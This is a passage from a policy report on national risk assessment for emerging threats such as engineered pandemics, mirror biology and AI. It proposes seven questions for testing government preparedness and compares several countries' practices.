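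This audit covered a threat that already had a record of attacks and accepted standards of protection. The Court would have fewer benchmarks for an engineered pathogen. Once the EU-wide assessment exists, the auditors could use it to check whether EU money goes to the threats it ranks highest. That would help most if the assessment were specific about AI and biology, since auditors can't easily criticise the Commission for neglecting a threat that the assessment doesn't list.

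### Outside analysts or the ministries themselves

Ministries can read secret files, know which plans have not been put into practice, and control the budget for any response. In Britain they also write the worst-case scenario for each risk they are responsible for. Because others will later judge a ministry against that scenario, it may prefer to describe one it can already handle.

The Dutch network weakens that link, because the seven core organisations share responsibility for the content and no single ministry scores its own risks. But the network still has close ties to government. The justice ministry's security coordinator commissions the work, the public health institute is a government agency, and two of the other core members are intelligence services. Including the intelligence services solves much of the problem of access to secrets, but it may also make some discussions awkward,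 since an intelligence officer cannot always explain to university researchers why a score seems too low.

The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts declines to say which threats matter most. It offers several ways to read the grid, by likelihood, by impact or by both, and leaves the choice to the people who write the strategy. This keeps the analysts out of politics and probably makes their scores more credible. But the network also gives up almost all influence over spending, because a minister can accept the whole analysis without changing a budget.

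The Commission is in a weaker position than either. It depends on member states for most intelligence, and they also run the hospitals, police forces and most other services that would have to respond. But it can see across borders, and it has some EU money to encourage governments to act.

For threats that have never occurred, outsiders are most valuable at the start, when they can suggest scenarios that no ministry has a reason to write. In the invented country, a university biologist might have asked about the DNA firms while the health and science ministries each left the subject to the other. But only a ministry could have written the screening rule and hired the inspectors. The Dutch could connect outsiders' scenarios to ministries' work by requiring the responsible ministry to publish, for every scenario in the analysis, what it would do, whether it has tested the plan and how much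 money it has set aside.

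## How to judge whether a strategy covers a new technology

Dutch analysts scored more than 60 scenarios in 2022 and apparently still had none for an engineered pandemic. The easiest way to find a gap like that is to pick one threat and look for it in everything the government has published. The GAO's six characteristics are less useful for this, because they test a document as a whole. Seven questions about the threat itself work better:

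- Does the government name it?
- Has anyone written a scenario for it?
- Over what period do officials assess it?
- Who owns it?
- What has the government paid for?
- Has anyone practised the response?
- What would make officials update the assessment early?

A government can answer all seven questions on paper without being any better prepared, so each answer needs supporting evidence. For mirror biology (building organisms from mirror-image molecules), Britain's published documents properly answer only the first.

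### What the OECD asks for

The questions draw heavily on the OECD's *Framework on management of emerging critical risks* (2024), which sets out seven steps for governments, from spotting a new risk to building the response into ordinary plans and budgets. The OECD defines an "emerging critical risk" as a nationally important risk that is either new or familiar but "evolving due to new or unfamiliar conditions". Mirror biology is an example of the first kind, and cyberattacks run by AI agents are an example of the second.

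The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* compares Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States with a description of good practice at each step. OECD staff read documents, sent out a questionnaire and interviewed officials, then rated each country's practices on a five-level scale from "nascent" to "pioneering". Israel reached "leading", the fourth level, or higher on most steps. Ireland was good at finding new risks but had done little planning for them. In the United States, the OECD studied only the Department of Homeland Security, where no single office was responsible for assessing all risks.

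The scale rates how well a government handles new risks in general, so a country could be rated "leading" and still have missed mirror biology. The ratings also rely heavily on what officials said about their own work. The seven questions apply to one threat at a time, and an outsider can try to answer most of them using public documents.

### The name and the scenario

The best evidence that a government has named a threat is an entry specific enough for a reader to tell what would have to happen for the threat to occur. "Emerging technologies" is too vague, because it could equally describe a minor accident with a delivery drone.

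Few governments name the largest threats. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study global catastrophic risk, examined five national risk assessments in a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*. They concluded that none seemed to include many such risks, if any, and that the same was true of nine assessments compared by another researcher, Kevin Kohler. Norway's assessment mentions in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the earth by several degrees, but does not discuss the global consequences.

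A document's scope often determines which threats it can include, so even a careful analysis of the hazards it covers will not reveal what it leaves out. In 2025, New Zealand's government published a draft briefing on long-term hazards that covered earthquakes, tsunamis, severe weather and solar storms. Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025), in *New government document on hazards*, praised it for trying to act before disasters instead of after them, but complained that it left out catastrophes caused by AI. Boyd and Wilson (2025) later made a similar complaint about nuclear war and bioengineered pandemics.

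Officials may also name a threat in a document that the people who need to know about it cannot read. Britain, for example, put its loss-of-control scenarios in a register that appears to be unpublished.

A usable scenario specifies how the event starts, how many people it affects and which services stop working. A scenario is not usable if it is too small to prepare anyone for the real danger. In the Dutch anthrax scenario, for example, the attack infected only people who inhaled the spores. According to Boyd and Wilson, Kohler found that Covid-19 had exceeded the most severe pandemic scenario in most national assessments. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories that roughly matched Covid-19, and both countries would have put a worse pandemic in the same category.

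Officials may also avoid writing scenarios for threats whose likelihood they cannot estimate. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a parliamentary committee, Hilton argued, based partly on twelve interviews with civil servants, that Britain's NSRA did not explore such risks enough. The government has since changed parts of the method, but departments must still give each acute risk a likelihood score.

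Reviewers can start without a score by using the approach in the OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*. Analysts look for early signs in places such as patents and crowd forecasts, then work out how a risk might develop in several imagined futures. The OECD also wants governments to understand risks "at source". This is good advice for new technologies, because a scenario that begins with the first patient mostly involves hospitals, and starting with a research proposal also brings in the people who could refuse to fund it.

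### How many years ahead

The evidence to look for is a stated number of years ahead that officials consider when they score risks. A foreword about "the decades ahead" is weak evidence if every score covers only the next two years.

*A rapid review of best practices in the development of risk registers*, which covers registers for public health emergencies, found that the most common outlook was five years, though some of the articles reviewed used or suggested 10 to 25 years. Boyd and Wilson, citing Kohler's work, report that the European Commission advises looking at least 25 to 35 years ahead. The Commission also advises governments to include any risk, however rare, whose impact would probably exceed 0.6% of gross national income.

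The table shows how the choice of period affects two hypothetical threats. The first has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year. The second cannot happen for ten years, because the technology does not exist yet, and then has the same 0.5% annual chance. Both calculations assume that the years are independent.

| Period | Possible from the start | Impossible for the first ten years |
|---|---|---|
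| 2 years | 1.0% | 0% |
| 5 years | 2.5% | 0% |
| 25 years | 11.8% | 7.2% |

On Britain's scale, the first threat would rise from the second of five likelihood bands to the third and then the fourth. This rise alone is a weak reason to look further ahead, because floods and power cuts also become more likely over 25 years.

If officials assess risk only over the next two or five years, a technology that nobody can yet use for harm scores zero, however dangerous it may become later. They then have no reason to start preparing, even if preparation would take ten years.

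The period chosen also affects how risks are ranked. Boyd and Wilson took six invented risks and varied the period (one year or 50), the severity of the scenario, the rule for making decisions, and the discount rate, which reduces the weight given to future harm. The order changed in seven of their eight analyses. At the 3% discount rate they tried, a death 25 years from now counts for slightly less than half as much as a death today. Reasonable people can disagree about all of these choices, but readers cannot tell how much a ranking depends on them unless officials publish them.

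Forecasts for 25 years ahead are less reliable than forecasts for two. A government could sensibly use two-year forecasts to decide how many ambulances to keep ready and 25-year forecasts to decide which research to regulate.

### Owner, money and practice

A threat has an owner if one named minister or official has to answer for a failure to act on it. Ownership is only nominal if several departments share the lead, or if the owner has no power to make others act. An American official told the OECD that leaders "may be reluctant to take on additional responsibilities without corresponding resources". Like Britain, Ireland gives each risk to a lead department, but Ireland has no standard procedure for new risks that affect several departments.

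Israel has a more promising arrangement. Its National Emergency Management Authority combines the threat assessments of many agencies into one document, which the cabinet approves and which legally binds every ministry. Ministries must also plan their response to risks that their mandates do not explicitly cover. This rule suits new technologies, because nobody wrote the existing mandates with them in mind. But Israel's unusual security problems make ministries take such plans seriously, so the same rule might achieve less in a safer country.

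A budget line, a signed contract or staff in post is evidence that a government has paid for a response. A legal power also counts, since the cheapest protection against a dangerous experiment may be a rule that lets someone stop it. A promise to act within existing resources is much weaker evidence, as is a spending total that includes things the government was already buying, such as Britain's 1.5% of GDP for security and resilience.

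Money also has to be available between budget rounds if the threat changes quickly. In Israel, when a new need arises mid-cycle, the emergency authority makes recommendations to the finance ministry and supports other ministries' requests. The OECD found no direct link between assessing new risks and setting budgets in the US Department of Homeland Security, where progress depended on a risk getting the leadership's attention. The revised recommendation that the OECD put out for consultation (OECD, 2026) would ask governments to use their risk assessments when deciding which capability gaps to close.

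The evidence that officials have practised a response is a dated exercise report that lists the faults found, and a later check that someone fixed them. A large exercise on a different threat is weak evidence, even if ministers mention it often.

Exercises on new risks are uncommon, according to the OECD, and Ireland had not held them regularly. South Korea has added electric vehicle fires and crowd disasters to its national drills. These are worth rehearsing, but they had already happened by the time the government added them. A crowd crush in Seoul's Itaewon district killed more than 150 people in 2022 and led the government to reform how it looks for new risks.

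An emergency that nobody has seen is harder to rehearse, but the exercise need not be expensive. Officials can meet for an afternoon while someone describes the first day of the crisis and asks each department which power it would use. If nobody can answer, the exercise has exposed a gap in the government's preparation.

### When to update

The standard way to answer the last question without committing to anything specific is to write "We keep all risks under review." A better answer specifies what would trigger an early update, who decides whether that has happened, and how soon the revision must follow.

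The interval between editions matters more for AI than for most risks. Hall (2025), in *What experts say about risks*, described Britain's risk register as biennial, and the next edition came slightly early, 18 months after the January 2025 edition. A flood plan will hardly go out of date in that time. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, were doubling in length roughly every four months.

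At that rate, 18 months is 4.5 doublings, or about 23-fold growth. The table applies the same rate to other governments' cycles. South Korea's committee on new risks meets twice a year, Ireland revises one of its two national assessments every year, and countries in the EU's civil protection scheme report their risks to the European Commission every three years.

| Cycle | Interval | Doublings | Growth in task length |
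|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's committee | 6 months | 1.5 | About 3-fold |
| Ireland's annual assessment | 12 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| British register, 2025 to 2026 | 18 months | 4.5 | About 23-fold |
| Reports to the European Commission | 36 months | 9 | 512-fold |

Nobody should take the larger figures too literally. Over the ten years that the US law on catastrophic risk allows between assessments, the same calculation gives more than billion-fold growth, which mostly shows that the trend cannot be extended that far. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. If task length started at one hour, it would reach that limit after 16 months, before the next British register came out.

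Task length also does not measure danger. An AI system might spend 20 hours harmlessly tidying a company's accounts, while a short answer to the wrong person could help an attacker. British officials update the classified assessment several times a year, so ministers had more recent information than the public during those 18 months. The calculation is a good reason to review the AI entries more often, but it does not measure how much the risk has grown.

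Some organisations want to move away from fixed cycles. Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, urged the EU in *De-risky business* (2026) to move from periodic assessments of economic security towards "more continuous risk intelligence". The Tony Blair Institute's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* describes national risk assessments as "living frameworks" that let governments adapt as threats change. The institute has a stake in this because it helps governments produce such assessments, but the argument is sound for threats that change quickly.

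Fixed review dates make scrutiny easier because anyone can see when officials miss one. With a trigger, people can dispute whether its condition has been met, and a department that does not want the extra work will usually decide that it hasn't. Continuous updating also makes scrutiny harder, because if officials change the assessment every month without keeping dated editions, Parliament has no earlier version to compare it with.

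Disasters are poor triggers for reviewing a strategy when a threat has no history, because the first event may be the catastrophe. Near misses are better triggers if reporting them is mandatory. Testing what a technology can do may give even earlier warning, if the test measures the relevant ability. For example, the threshold for hacking ability in the US order on frontier AI might prompt a timely review of cyber risks, but it would not show that the same model had become better at helping people misuse biology.

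The best arrangement is probably to review the whole assessment on a fixed date, with written triggers for earlier reviews of the few entries that change fastest. Someone outside the department that owns the risk, such as a chief scientific adviser, should decide whether a trigger has been met.

### Mirror biology

Nobody has built a mirror organism, so there are no past events to count. The table applies the seven questions to the British documents described earlier.

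| Question | What Britain has published | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A description in the July 2026 progress report | Yes |
| Scenario | Apparently none | No |
| Period | Medium to long term, without a number of years | Partly |
| Owner | A lead minister for biological security as a whole | Partly |
| Money | Apparently nothing set aside for this threat | No |
| Practice | A pandemic exercise about a new enterovirus | No |
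| Early update | A plan to follow the science, apparently without a trigger | No |

Some of these answers are reasonable at this stage. An exercise on the scale of Pegasus would be odd for an organism that does not exist, and the government may have a classified scenario. But the government could supply several of the missing answers with very little effort.

A first scenario could be entirely administrative. A university asks a research funder to support work that might lead to a mirror organism, and the funder's staff are worried. Officials would have to find out whether any rule lets the funder refuse on safety grounds, whether that rule would also stop a company from doing the same work with its own money, and whom to call if the laboratory is abroad. They could work through these questions with funders and regulators in an afternoon, without discussing how to build the organism.

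Prevention deserves most of the attention for an organism that patients' immune systems do not recognise, because the extra hospital beds and faster tests in a typical pandemic plan might help much less against it.

The science department, DSIT, would be the natural owner. But it also promotes the biotechnology industry, so someone else should decide when the evidence has changed enough for an update.

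That update would have to come early because governments regulate slowly. Ministers may take four years just to decide whether synthesis screening should be compulsory. If a rule on mirror biology took as long, and officials started when scientists thought the first organism was two years away, the rule would arrive two years late. A better trigger would be an independent panel's judgement that someone could build a mirror organism within ten years. The panel might well be wrong, so the entry would also need a fixed review date.

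A two-year or five-year likelihood score would probably be close to zero for now. If officials also had to look 25 years ahead, they would at least have to discuss when the likelihood might rise.

### Whether a longer list dilutes priorities

A government that prepared in this way for every threat a scientist could describe would have little time to prepare for more familiar ones, such as floods. The White House had a similar worry in June 2026 when it rejected "speculative" scenarios. This is a real problem, particularly for local planners. Those in Britain had trouble keeping up with the national assessment even before it included mirror biology.

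Most of the cost of covering a threat comes from writing scenarios, holding exercises and buying equipment. If a government keeps a watch list of 40 speculative threats, and an official spends two weeks a year on each, checking that it has an owner and that nothing has set off its trigger, the work takes 80 weeks a year, or about two full-time staff. The government would write scenarios only for threats where the evidence had become stronger or someone had found a cheap way to prevent them. Local planners would not need to read the watch list.

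Reviewers can also narrow a long list of threats to a few priorities. An OECD expert group on AI reviewed about 250 sources and identified 36 possible future risks, according to the OECD. Its members rated each risk by its importance and by how much anyone could do about it, then chose ten priorities after further discussion. This is a sensible way to choose what to work on now, but it lowers the rank of threats that nobody knows how to stop, which may be the ones that most need research. The other 26 risks should therefore stay on the watch list.

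Boyd and Wilson would go further and rank risks by expected harm, the likelihood of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. They dislike the usual grid because it can place very different risks side by side. In one of their examples, two risks fell in the same high-priority region although one had 20 times the expected deaths of the other. By their estimates, several threats to human survival each carry more expected harm per year than all the usual natural hazards combined, even counting only people alive today, which implies that the familiar risks are diluting priorities.

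A high expected death toll is a good reason to put an unlikely threat on the list, but a weaker basis for dividing a budget, because nobody can check the probabilities. Suppose a threat has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which would justify a large programme. If the true chance is a hundred times lower, the expected toll is 10 a year, and the money might save more lives if spent on flood defences. Anyone can also make a threat rank higher by imagining a bigger disaster.

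Uncertain numbers alone are no reason to leave a threat out of a strategy, because governments already accept them for natural hazards. Boyd and Wilson cite Swiss assessments that put the annual chance of a particular severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. Kohler's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, published by CSS, found noteworthy differences in how nine European countries and the insurer Swiss Re rated five shared dangers, including pandemics and nuclear accidents.

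The watch list will stay manageable only if officials can also remove threats from it. Each entry could have a date on which someone has to argue for keeping it, and officials could drop any threat that an outside panel no longer thinks could plausibly cause serious harm. Britain has removed a threat before, when it took the disruption of Russian gas supplies off its register in 2026.
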